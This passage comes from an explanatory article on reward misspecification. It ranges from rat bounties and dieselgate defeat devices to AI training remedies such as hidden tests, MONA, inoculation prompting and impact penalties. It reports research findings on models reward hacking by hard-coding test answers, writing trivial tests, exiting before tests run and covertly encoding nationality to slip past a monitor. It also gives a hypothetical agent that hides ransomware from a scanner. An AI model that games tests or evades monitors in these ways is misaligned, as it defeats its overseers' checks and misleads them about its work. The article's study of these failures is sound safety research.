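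In the paper's example of a coding agent that maintains a company's software, an outcome is the whole future record of requests, data and test results. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might need millions or billions of them, though these figures are illustrative guesses.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a broken vase is bad gives no information about whether a broken lamp is bad. People and machines generalise much better than that. A second theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes, and the paper argues that this hardly helps, because outcomes in a group will tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The argument depends heavily on that assumption. If a group is broad enough that the agent can nearly always reach something in it, 1/p falls to about 1, and most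 of the supposed burden disappears.

If the assumptions hold, a designer with a fixed objective has to limit what the agent can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, however few bits the designer can supply, some written reward and some level of optimisation will usually do better than a system that knows nothing. In practice, developers can limit an agent by keeping it close to an existing way of behaving or by stopping its training early. The proof doesn't show how to find the right level of optimisation, and the improvement may be small. Limits also give up some of the benefits of a more capable system, so the paper suggests updating the objective as the agent works, but it leaves open when that would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

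## How can a designer remove or weaken a perverse incentive?

To remove or weaken a perverse incentive, the designer has to change what earns the reward, how easily someone can fake it, or how much the reward is worth. Listing more dangers does little, because causing the harm still earns the reward. If someone had warned the officials in Hanoi that people might farm rats, inspectors would have known what to look for, but each tail would still have been worth a cent. An impact penalty can also fail, as it does with the cleaning robot that makes a spill and then mops it up.

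### Paying for the result

The most direct remedy is to score the outcome the designer wants instead of the activity that usually produces it. If a city pays a contractor more when a survey finds fewer rats, breeding rats lowers the contractor's income. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives a classroom example of scoring the activity by mistake. A teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, so she bases part of the grade on the number of questions. Students then ask questions that waste everyone's time.

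Results are usually slower and more expensive to measure than activities, and they depend partly on luck. A wet winter may change the number of rats more than the contractor does. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, calculate the extra pay a worker needs for bearing this kind of risk as

½ × r × α² × σ²

Here α is the pay per unit of measured result, σ² is the variance due to luck, and r is how much the worker dislikes risk. Because α is squared, halving it cuts this cost to a quarter.

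### Protecting the measurement

Scoring the result doesn't help if the person being paid for it can alter the measurement. In 1989, according to Holmstrom and Milgrom, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography students answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating. A school system can make such cheating harder by having outsiders set and supervise the tests.

Independent measurement costs money. It also gives someone else a chance to cheat because, as Manheim points out, administrators can manipulate a measure too. Better measurement also wouldn't have stopped Hanoi's rat farms, because an honest count would have included the farmed rats.

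### Several measures, or secret ones

A city could pay partly for dead rats and partly for a fall in rat sightings, which a rat farm doesn't produce. Manheim adds that a new measure can also protect something the score left out. If reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art doesn't affect the score, and even a rough measure of art gives the school a reason to keep teaching it. But the measures need different weaknesses, since testing more subjects doesn't help if students cheat on tests. More testing also takes time away from lessons.

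The designer can also keep people from knowing which measure will count. Suppose the city pays 10 coins for a good score that costs 6 to fake, so a cheat gains 4. The city then switches to two measures, each of which costs 6 to fake, and picks one at random afterwards to decide the payment. Faking one measure earns 5 coins on average, 1 less than it costs, and faking both costs 12 to earn 10. Honest work that improves both measures still earns 10.

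Secret measures tend to leak as people see who receives rewards and work out why. Manheim therefore considers them most useful when the designer uses each one only once, as when examiners write new questions every year. Choosing the measure at random, or after the work is finished, can seem unfair, and people who can't tell what earns the reward may stop trying.

### Random audits

An audit lets the designer keep a simple measure and check only some of the cases. Let g be what the cheat gains, p the chance of detection, and F everything the cheat loses when caught, including any payment they have to return. Cheating stops paying on average when

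p × F > g

A farmed rat that costs 6 coins and earns 10 has a gain of 4. Suppose inspectors check one rat in ten and recognise half of the farmed rats they check. The chance of detection is then 5%, so F must be more than 80 coins, which means returning the 10 coins and paying a fine of more than 70. If inspectors checked four rats in ten, F would only need to be more than 20.

A breeder who has only 50 coins can't lose 80, so the city must raise the chance of detection above 8% or reduce the bounty. A bounty of 8 coins reduces the gain to 2, and a loss of just over 40 is then enough at the original inspection rate.

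Large frauds are easier to deter. If each rat has an independent 5% chance of detection, a breeder who hands in 100 farmed rats has a 99.4% chance of being caught at least once. The breeder gains 400 coins from the batch, so a total loss of about 403 coins if caught, or about 4 per rat, is enough to deter the fraud.

Heavy penalties make inspectors' mistakes expensive for honest hunters. If inspectors mistake one wild rat in 20 for a farmed one, the 10% chance of a check and the 80-coin loss cost an honest hunter an average of 0.4 coins per rat. The condition also assumes that people know the odds and care only about their average payoff, but a breeder who has never met an inspector may ignore the risk.

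### Paying less per unit of score

Paying less reduces the gain from cheating, but it also reduces the reward for honest work. A designer can use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to help balance these two effects.

In one version, a homeowner hires a building contractor, who divides effort between working carefully, t₁, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time, t₂, which is measurable. The contractor receives a fixed sum plus α for each unit of the measured result. The contractor can shift effort freely between the tasks because the burden of the work depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂.

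Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. On a flat wage, the contractor works that amount and doesn't mind how the time is divided, so the owner can choose the best split.

If α is positive, however small, moving an hour from careful work to speed raises the contractor's pay and leaves their effort unchanged. This is true of every hour, so the contractor keeps moving time until none is left for careful work.

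For example, suppose the contractor is content to work 8 hours a day, and working T hours in total has a personal cost of (T − 8)² ÷ 2. The day's work is worth 10 × √(t₁ × t₂) to the owner, and the measured result is t₂.

| Bonus per measured hour, α | Careful work | Measured work | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 hours | 4 hours | 40 |
| 0.1 | 0 hours | 8.1 hours | 0 |
| 2 | 0 hours | 10 hours | 0 |

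The larger bonus makes the contractor work longer, but the job is still worthless because the unmeasured task gets no effort. With a negative bonus, the contractor would put no effort into the measured task instead. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a flat wage is best whenever the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured task, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk.

The result is less extreme if effort moves less freely. When the measure is accurate and the worker still does some of both tasks, the best rate is

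α = (value of measured work) − (value of unmeasured work) × d

where d is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. If another unit of either task is worth 1 and d is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If d is 1, the best rate is zero. When the measured task makes the other one easier, d is negative and the rate should be above 1.

Strictly speaking, the neglected careful work is an omission, like the neglected lectures of professors who are promoted for research. But Holmstrom and Milgrom note that a similar trade-off arises when someone can manipulate the measure. A simple example can include the harm as well. Suppose a worker earns α per point by honest effort e, which is worth 1 per unit and costs the worker e² ÷ 2, or by cheating m, which costs k × m² ÷ 2 and does harm h per unit. The worker chooses e = α and m = α ÷ k. The rate that leaves worker and employer best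 off together is

α = (k − h) ÷ (k + 1)

If k is 1 and cheating does no harm beyond the wasted effort, the best rate is 0.5. It falls to 0.25 if h is 0.5, and to zero if h is 1. A flat wage is therefore best when cheating is easy and does a lot of harm.

Real contracts offer some support for the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food franchisees paid at most 10% of sales in royalties, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically had no explicit bonus for sales or profit. They argue that the chains avoided bonuses so that managers wouldn't neglect the long-term value of the business, which is hard to measure. But a bonus may be missing for other reasons. In home building, for instance, owners change their plans so often that a bonus for finishing on time might be unenforceable.

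An employer can also split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another on a flat wage. Manheim suggests paying for reaching a standard and nothing beyond it, which removes the reason to push the score to an extreme. However, a limit can become a target. After regulators capped airline crews' working hours, airlines tried to schedule crews as close to the cap as possible.

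### Hidden tests in AI training

Developers can't train an AI system by reinforcement learning if it gets the same reward for everything, because it learns from differences in reward. They can still make cheating harder, for example by hiding some of the tests, so that the model can't write a program that simply stores the answers to them.

Hidden tests revealed this kind of cheating in two experiments. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, gave a model programming problems with one visible test and two hidden ones. They counted a solution as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed the others. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, had a language model write tests for a programming task and then write a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its reward rose, but its programs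 did badly on high-quality tests that the researchers had held back.

Both experiments used hidden tests to measure cheating but didn't include them in the reward. If developers included them, storing answers to the visible tests would no longer be rewarded. Over many rounds of training, however, a model might learn from its rewards what the hidden tests check, much as people work out a secret measure.

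Hidden tests also don't close every loophole. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. One exploit was to end the program before any test ran, which could defeat a hidden test as easily as a visible one. Models that learned to hack did so nearly 100% of the time by the end of training, and also behaved worse in unrelated scenarios, including one where they could frame a colleague. Models trained on a version with all the loopholes closed did not show this increase in misbehaviour.

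### Staying close to a trusted policy

Developers can also limit how far training moves an agent from an existing way of behaving. A limit based on human driving would have discouraged the traffic program from raising average speed by stopping cars before a junction, since human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely.

*Correlated Proxies* gives a lower bound on what this kind of training achieves. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the trusted policy, and measure gains in standard deviations of reward under that policy. Then

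gain in true reward ≥ (1 ÷ r) × [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

The quantity χ² (chi-squared) is zero if the new policy meets every situation and takes every action as often as the trusted one. It rises steeply if the new policy often does things that the trusted policy rarely does. Suppose r is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1. If χ² is 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the true reward may fall by up to 0.25. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does something that the trusted policy never does.

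A penalty that covers only actions can miss the harmful situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. An agent could give slightly less insulin each time, staying close to normal practice at every step, and still push the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in three simulations, where a number closer to zero is better.

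| Simulation | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Limit on actions | Limit on situations and actions | Training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both limits prevented the collapse that came from maximising the proxy alone. But limiting actions brought no real improvement on the trusted policy in the epidemic and diabetes simulations. Even the broader limit missed most of the possible gain in the epidemic simulation, because an agent that must stay close to existing practice can't reach a much better policy that differs greatly from it. The figures also somewhat overstate how well the limits would work in practice, because they come from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, and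 a real developer couldn't observe the true reward.

Developers already use a limit on actions when they train chatbots on human ratings. The two kinds of limit are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for an agent that takes many steps.

### Approving steps instead of rewarding outcomes

Many exploits take more than one step. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. The agent can earn more by pushing a box in front of the camera and then scoring twice. Blocking the camera earns no reward itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives that step credit for the later rewards it makes possible.

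Farquhar and colleagues' method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes that credit. The agent learns to maximise only

immediate reward + approval

for each step. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The overseer looks ahead so that the agent doesn't have to, and must judge the step without seeing how it turned out. The agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later exploit unless the overseer thinks the preparation is a good idea. In terms of causal diagrams, no path runs from the current action through future states to the quantity the agent maximises.

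With MONA, the model that wrote its own tests got a lower measured reward but did better on the held-back tests. In another experiment, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully if the applicant was English than if she was Welsh.

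The approval must not depend on results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on the loan decisions that a fixed copy of the model then made, the smuggling returned.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) rechecked the original team's published data. Agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and in none under MONA, where they did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. This confirms the reported figures, but Heath did not independently rerun the experiment. He also replaced the perfect overseer with a learned one, which a real project would need. The best version never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training. His pilot runs were very short, so it remains unclear whether a learned overseer can make MONA both safe and useful.

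MONA doesn't prevent an exploit that takes a single step, such as writing a program that stores the expected answers. An agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step. The agent is also unlikely to discover a brilliant plan that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder.

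### Asking the model to cheat

Inoculation prompting leaves the faulty reward in place and changes the instructions to match it. During training, developers tell the model to cheat. They hope it will learn to cheat only when asked, and so behave properly once they remove the instruction.

Wichers and colleagues trained a small language model entirely on programs that passed the visible test by storing its answer. Without special instructions, the model learned to do the same. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the given test, it did this less after training, and with two of the four prompts they tried, it wrote correct programs more often than before training. Wording also mattered in a separate experiment on flattery, where telling the model to "behave as if" the user's answer was correct worked much better than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

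In those experiments the models copied finished examples. Anthropic's 2025 study of models that learned to cheat in real coding environments had already found that the method worked in reinforcement learning, where a model discovers exploits for itself. Two studies from 2026 found similar benefits. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated almost every time with the instruction and almost never without it. Jose and Stastny found that models trained with such a prompt still learned to hack, but misbehaved in other scenarios about as little as models that had never learned to hack. However, they also cite a 2026 replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit.

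Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before training, using about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find faults. The model came to speak well of hacking, even when challenged, but its stated opinions were a poor guide to what it would learn next. After it learned to hack, it misbehaved more than hacking models without any inoculation, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36.

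Even when inoculation works, cheating still earns the reward in training, and the model can still do it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide bad behaviour that particular triggers still bring out. A model that cheats only when a prompt asks for it might also cheat when a user's request happens to resemble the training instruction, so developers should test it with such requests too.

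### Is it enough to patch exploits one at a time?

According to Farquhar and colleagues, developers mostly deal with reward hacking by patching: they notice bad behaviour and change the reward so that the behaviour no longer scores well. This can work without finding every exploit. Suppose honest work scores 70 and four exploits score 100, 90, 80 and 60. After each of the first two patches, the agent switches to the next-best exploit. After the third, honest work scores highest, so the fourth exploit doesn't need a patch.

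The results with closed loopholes in Jose and Stastny's experiment support patching, though they had built the loopholes themselves and knew where all of them were. Patches also accumulate, and developers can reuse them in other training environments. Farquhar and colleagues designed MONA as an alternative, but they don't recommend MONA for current systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring and detection first.

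Patching exploits is harder when honest work scores badly. On an impossible task, any remaining exploit scores higher than honest work, so removing impossible tasks may help more than closing another loophole.

The main objection is that developers can patch only what they notice. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money by sending ransomware, software that locks people's files until they pay. The developers penalise the agent whenever a scanner detects the malicious code. The agent might stop, or it might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Compressing the code lowers p, the chance of detection in the audit condition, and can make cheating worthwhile again.

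The loan experiment shows that a monitor can miss an exploit, since the model covertly used nationality while almost never triggering a penalty. It doesn't show that the penalty taught the model to hide this, because in one run the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone instead. They suspect that the model was reluctant to mention nationality before training.

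The disagreement therefore depends on whether overseers will keep noticing exploits as agents improve. Patching is a sensible first choice while exploits are visible and the damage is reversible. If an agent can hide what it does, or its first successful exploit could do permanent harm, patching is a poor choice, and MONA or a strict limit on new behaviour may be worth the loss of performance.

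## When does the repair of one failure cause the other?

Adding an omitted hazard to an objective can create a perverse incentive. Once the hazard counts against the score, the optimizer can improve its score by making the hazard look smaller, which may be easier than reducing it.

Suppose a factory's objective omits its smoke. Cleaning the smoke would take 5 points' worth of effort, and hiding it from the inspector would take 1. The designer then adds a penalty for any smoke the inspector sees.

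| | Do nothing | Hide the smoke | Clean the smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0 | −1 | −5 |
| Penalty of 3 | −3 | −1 | −5 |
| Penalty of 6 | −6 | −1 | −5 |

Without a penalty, the factory does nothing. With a penalty of 3 or 6, it hides the smoke, and the size of the penalty makes no difference because the factory never pays it. If hiding were impossible, the factory would clean up under a penalty of 6 but would pay a penalty of 3. The designer therefore needs a penalty larger than the cost of cleaning and an inspection that makes hiding the smoke harder than cleaning it.

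Removing a perverse incentive can also create an omission, because a designer who drops everything that people can fake may drop things that matter. A school system might stop counting essays because teachers inflate the marks, but its score then leaves out writing. Excluding newer factories from the carbon credit scheme for HFC-23 kept anyone from profiting by building one for the credits, but it also gave their owners no reason to stop releasing the gas.

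### Carbon targets and diesel cars

In 1998 Europe's carmakers agreed to reduce the average carbon dioxide (CO₂) emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008. They missed the target, and in 2009 the EU passed a binding limit of 130 grams for 2015. *European dieselization* (Del Rosal, 2021) reports that researchers usually regard the 1998 agreement as the start of Europe's diesel boom. Every EU country except the UK also taxed diesel fuel less than petrol. Diesel's share of new cars more than doubled from its mid-1990s level before falling again.

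Diesel cars emit about 20% less CO₂ than otherwise identical petrol cars, but more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which include nitrogen dioxide, a gas that harms health, and help form ozone and fine particles. Linn (2016), in *Interactions between Climate and Local Air Pollution Policies*, used car registrations from nine European countries to simulate a tax proportional to a car's CO₂ emissions. The tax lowered the average CO₂ emissions of new cars by 1.3% but raised their NOx emissions by 3.6%, because it moved buyers from petrol to diesel. A tax on the carbon in fuel achieved the same reduction in CO₂ with a tenth of the increase in NOx. Linn assumed that cars met their NOx limits on the road, so the real increase would probably be larger.

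A diesel car that emitted no NOx would have met the carbon target just as easily, so NOx was an omitted hazard of that target. EU law limited NOx separately, but it let diesel cars emit about three times as much as petrol cars.

The growth in diesel sales brought little climate benefit in return. *CO2-equivalent emissions from European passenger vehicles* (Helmers, Leitao and colleagues, 2019) compared what happened between 1995 and 2015 with a scenario in which diesel sales stayed low. Total greenhouse gas emissions from cars differed by only 0.3%.

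### Passing the test instead of meeting the limit

The EU then tightened its NOx limits for diesel cars. The limits in this table come from the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the “dieselgate” scandal* (2019), and the road figures are approximate averages.

| Standard | Compulsory for new cars from | Diesel limit, mg/km | On the road, mg/km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 3 | 2001 | 500 | |
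| Euro 4 | 2006 | 250 | 800 |
| Euro 5 | 2011 | 180 | 800 |
| Euro 6 | September 2015 | 80 | 450 |

The road figure for Euro 4 is based on *Impacts and mitigation of excess diesel NOx emissions* (Anenberg, Miller and colleagues, 2017), which estimates that these cars emitted 3.2 times their limit. Tightening the limit eventually reduced pollution, but by much less than the law required.

Regulators enforced the limits with a laboratory test. A car ran on rollers for 20 minutes at a temperature between 20 and 30 °C, following a fixed pattern of speeds that averaged 34 kilometres per hour. A manufacturer could therefore sell a car that met the limits during the test but exceeded them the rest of the time.

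Degraeuwe and Weiss (2017), in *Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail*, concluded that the emission controls of the seven diesel cars they studied must have worked differently during the official laboratory test. Working at the European Commission's research centre, they checked the common explanation that the test was too gentle to represent normal driving. They measured the cars' emissions on the road and picked out the moments when speed, acceleration, CO₂ output and temperature matched the test. If gentle driving explained the difference, NOx emissions at those moments should have been close to the laboratory result. The median was about three times as high, compared with 3.7 times for all the driving together. The same method gave a difference of only 13% for two more demanding laboratory tests, so the method was probably not at fault.

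Government tests in Britain, France and Germany had similar results. Nearly all of the 134 cars passed the official test, but when drivers repeated its speed pattern on a road, Euro 5 cars averaged 4.5 times the limit and Euro 6 cars 4.7 times. Manufacturers said they had to reduce the controls in cold weather to protect the engine. But these road tests took place at about 10 °C, close to the normal temperature for driving in Europe, and 16% of the Euro 6 cars still met the limit. None of the road tests took place between 20 and 30 °C, so they couldn't separate the effect of cold from the effect of leaving the laboratory, but Degraeuwe and Weiss found high emissions in that range too.

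In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of breaking American emission standards. The company then admitted that 11 million diesel cars worldwide contained a "defeat device", software that detected a laboratory test and turned on the full emission controls. In the US it agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1.45 billion and a criminal fine of $2.8 billion, on top of repairs, buybacks and other payments. The European Court of Auditors reported that, by early 2019, no EU country had fined a manufacturer for breaking the rules on approving new cars.

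The limit added NOx to the objective, but it also rewarded manufacturers for faking the result. If cars could not have run differently in the laboratory than on the road, manufacturers would have had to pay for controls that worked there or fail the test.

Volkswagen accounted for only part of the excess NOx. Anenberg and colleagues attribute most of the excess to test procedures that legally permitted higher emissions in normal driving, while Degraeuwe and Weiss put more emphasis on defeat strategies. The two accounts can overlap, because a manufacturer could use a legal exception for protecting the engine to turn down the emission controls for most of the year.

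### How many people died?

Anenberg and colleagues estimate that NOx emitted above the legal limits by diesel vehicles in 11 large markets caused about 38,000 premature deaths worldwide in 2015 (95% confidence interval 23,000 to 47,000). The estimate covers all manufacturers, so Volkswagen's vehicles account for only part of it. Lorries and buses produced more than three-quarters of the excess NOx. In the EU, however, cars and other light vehicles caused 6 in 10 of the deaths, according to the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation.

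Estimates for Europe vary. The campaign group Transport & Environment reported a 2017 study that attributed more than 4,500 deaths a year to diesel cars' excess emissions. CREA's *124,000 premature deaths in EU and UK so far* (2025) announced a report commissioned by the environmental law group ClientEarth. Its total averages roughly 8,000 deaths a year since 2009, even though CREA counted only emissions more than twice the legal limit. All these estimates indicate that the harm was large, but its exact size is uncertain because they come from models that depend on assumptions about how pollution spreads and how much it harms people.

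### New tests, new incentives

The EU added a road test for NOx with a temporary limit of 168 mg/km, well below the earlier average of about 450 mg/km. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had met this limit. But the test does not cover aggressive driving or temperatures below −7 °C, and the European Court of Auditors warned that manufacturers might tune cars to the conditions it does cover. Testing cars outside those conditions would reduce this risk.

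Official CO₂ emissions of new cars fell by almost 31% between 2001 and 2016, but emissions on the road fell by only 9%. Manufacturers could lower the official figure by adjusting the brakes, raising the tyre pressure or disconnecting the alternator. The EU therefore introduced a more realistic laboratory test. It also planned to set later targets for the whole EU fleet as percentage cuts from a starting point for 2021, which would be based on laboratory tests. A higher starting point would make those targets easier to meet, so manufacturers had a reason to declare high values. For example, a 30% cut from 100 grams leaves 70, while the same cut from 104.5 leaves about 73. The Commission examined 114 vehicles and found that declared values averaged about 4.5% above measured ones, and were 15% above in one case. It responded by basing the starting point on measured values.

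Reducing soot also raised the share of nitrogen dioxide in diesel exhaust. *Evaluation of NOx emissions of a retrofitted Euro 5 passenger car* (2018) explains that exhaust systems deliberately turn more of the NOx into nitrogen dioxide, partly because this helps to burn the soot caught in the filter. A limit on total NOx does not prevent this change in the mixture. Harrison and Beddows (2017), in *Efficacy of Recent Emissions Controls on Road Vehicles in Europe*, found that particles in British and French air declined after 2010 because of the filters, while nitrogen dioxide changed little between 1995 and 2015. The filters still did a lot of good, and the growing number of diesel cars also kept nitrogen dioxide high.

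### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit after maintenance at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tall tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed into an old vent system, shot out of the top of a stack and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near temporary office trailers, and injured 180.

BP had judged safety at the refinery largely by its rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, concluded in 2007 that the low injury rate had given a false picture of the risk of fires, explosions and toxic leaks. The Board also blamed cost-cutting, worn equipment and weak oversight by BP's directors. The same year, an independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, reviewed BP's five American refineries and found that BP's reliance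 on injury rates had hindered its understanding of these risks, although it noted that other companies relied on them too.

An explosion eventually appears in the injury rate, but too late to serve as a warning. If neglect raises the chance of a major explosion from 1 in 1,000 each year to 1 in 100, the neglected refinery still has no explosion in 99 years out of 100, and its injury rate can look as good as a well-run refinery's. Managers who watch only the injury rate could even improve it by moving money from maintenance to preventing falls.

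The danger of explosion was an omitted hazard, since the refinery didn't need a dangerous tower to achieve a low injury rate. The obvious repair is to measure explosion risk as well, for example by counting leaks and overdue inspections. After the accident, the American oil industry adopted a standard that counts releases of dangerous material, which happen much more often than explosions. But the Chemical Safety Board had found that workers at Texas City ticked off safety requirements they hadn't met. A bonus for completed inspections might therefore have produced more ticks without making the equipment safer.

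### Bonuses for low injury rates

Many companies pay workers for avoiding recorded injuries. Suppose each member of a crew of 20 gets $200 for each month with no recorded injury. Reporting a sprained wrist could then cost the crew $4,000, so colleagues may press the injured worker to keep quiet. The scheme contains a perverse incentive because the crew would earn fewer bonuses if nobody could hide an injury.

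Good evidence that repairing one failure causes the other is hard to find. In 1999 Glenn Pransky and colleagues published a study of three industrial sites where managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but about 30% said they had lost work time or needed lighter duties because of one. Workers gave several reasons for not reporting, including fear of punishment and a belief that pain was a normal part of the job. Under-reporting at these sites was serious, but the study doesn't show how much of it was due to the safety target rather than the other reasons.

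Hester Lipscomb and colleagues (2013) surveyed about 1,000 apprentice carpenters in the US. Injury reporting was about 50% less common where employers disciplined workers for getting hurt, but prizes and other safety incentives had little clear relationship with it. In 2012, the US Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal programmes for Congress, found little research on safety incentives, although several experts linked some types of scheme to under-reporting. The evidence that punishment suppresses reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that bonuses do, though both give workers a reason not to report injuries.

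An employer can avoid some of this by using injury reports to find hazards without tying pay to the number of reports. Paying for each report would encourage workers to speak up, but some would file trivial reports for the money.

### Impact penalties that backfire

Impact penalties, which discourage an agent from changing the world unnecessarily, can also create perverse incentives. The simplest kind penalises any difference from the starting state. Amodei and colleagues point out that an agent with this penalty would resist changes made by other people and by nature. For example, a cleaning robot might stop someone from rearranging the furniture.

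Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found the same problem in a method that rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks within reach. If a person eats some food, nobody can use that food in a later task, so the agent gains by taking it away. They call this an interference incentive and define it by removing the reward for the current task and leaving only the extra reward. Let W(π) be the total extra reward from policy π, and let π′ be a default policy such as doing nothing. There is an interference incentive if some policy π satisfies

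W(π) > W(π′)

The agent could gain by meddling even if it had no task. Krakovna and colleagues removed this incentive by giving credit only for future tasks that would also have been possible if the agent had done nothing. The food would have been eaten anyway, so the agent gets no credit for saving it. They proved that this works in worlds without randomness, and their agents behaved as intended in small grid worlds.

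Penalizing an agent for any difference from a world where it did nothing can reward it for undoing its own work. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, and the penalty is 0.3. If the robot leaves the vase safe, it scores 0.7, because the vase would have broken had it done nothing. If it collects its point and then puts the vase back on the belt, where it breaks, it scores 1.

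Turner and colleagues' comparison with doing nothing at that moment prevents this, because doing nothing leaves the vase safe once it is off the belt. However, this comparison can miss harm that will result from the agent's earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The agent can be penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door, but closing the door afterwards doesn't remove that penalty. Once the door is open, the broken vase is part of the do-nothing future, so the agent has no reason to close the door.

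This repair removes a perverse incentive but omits a hazard. A designer wants the agent to undo the effect of opening the door but not the rescue of the vase, and which effects the agent should undo depends on what people want. Krakovna and colleagues recommend comparing outcomes with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start, because this handles delayed harm more reliably, but the designer must then watch for agents that undo useful work.

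Another proposal is to penalise an agent's ability to influence the world, so that a cleaning robot wouldn't carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One measure of influence is empowerment, which is the most information that the agent's choice of actions can convey about the future state. A robot that can either break a vase or leave it whole has one bit of empowerment over the vase, and none once the vase is broken. As Amodei and colleagues note, a penalty on empowerment could therefore reward the robot for destroying the vase to remove the option of breaking it later. The measure also ignores the size of an effect, since the choice of whether to press a button that cuts off power to a million homes also counts as one bit.

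Without the penalty, a robot would have no reason to seek out a vase and smash it. These examples from Amodei and colleagues are thought experiments, so they show what behavior such penalties reward but not how often a trained agent would discover that behavior.

### Checking a draft objective

A designer can check an objective for both failures before using it, and again after each repair. Suppose a company asks a coding agent to make five failing tests pass and scores it one point for each. Four tests fail because of faults the agent can fix. The fifth test is wrong because it expects a function that recognises prime numbers to reject 7.

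The designer starts by listing dangers, including ones unrelated to the tests. The agent might damage a live database, expose passwords or break a feature that no test covers. Hazard analysis gives some support for making the list methodically, since people using structured methods find causes they would otherwise miss. But deciding which losses belong on the list takes judgement, and nobody can tell how many are missing.

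Next, the designer looks for the easiest way for the agent to score well. The agent could delete the tests, edit the expected answers or write code that recognises each test. Coding agents have done all three in experiments, so this step is well supported by evidence. The designer can also run the agent in an isolated copy of the project and see what it tries, although a more capable agent may later find another way.

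The existence test and the score test then sort the dangers. Here the best possible score under the original objective is 5.

| Harm | If the agent had another coding task | Best score if the harm were impossible | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage to the live database | The danger remains | 5 | Give the agent a copy |
| A broken feature that no test covers | The danger remains | 5 | Run wider tests and review the code |
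| Changing or evading a test | The reason to do it may disappear | 4 | Protect the tests and let the agent report a faulty one |

If the fifth test were correct and the agent could fix every fault, the best score without cheating would also be 5. The company doesn't know in advance whether both conditions hold, so it should assume that cheating might give a higher score. The calculation is simple once the designer knows the possible scores, but estimating them and deciding how to describe each harm take judgement.

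In experiments with impossible tests, strict instructions sharply reduced cheating by one model but worked less well with another, so blocking changes to the test files is safer than relying on a prompt. How much the company should spend on review depends on how much a failure would cost it.

The designer then repeats the checks on the new objective. Suppose the company gives a point for each test the agent reports as faulty, so that honest work can score as high as cheating. The agent can now report all five tests and score 5 without fixing anything. If a person must confirm each report before it earns a point, the agent can score 5 by fixing the four faults and correctly reporting the bad test. Cheating then can't score higher than honest work, if the reviewer is reliable and the agent can't evade the protected tests.

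The company might also worry about broken features and subtract 0.05 points for every line of code the agent changes. A proper repair of 40 lines would then earn 1 point and lose 2, while a two-line trick that detects the test would earn the same point and lose only 0.1. The penalty, meant to limit side effects, makes cheating score higher than an honest repair. Wider tests that the agent can't see would be better, although they protect only the features somebody thought to test.

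Protecting the test files also prevents the agent from making legitimate changes to them. If the company changes what its software should do, some old tests will need updating. The agent can report those tests, but a person has to update them.

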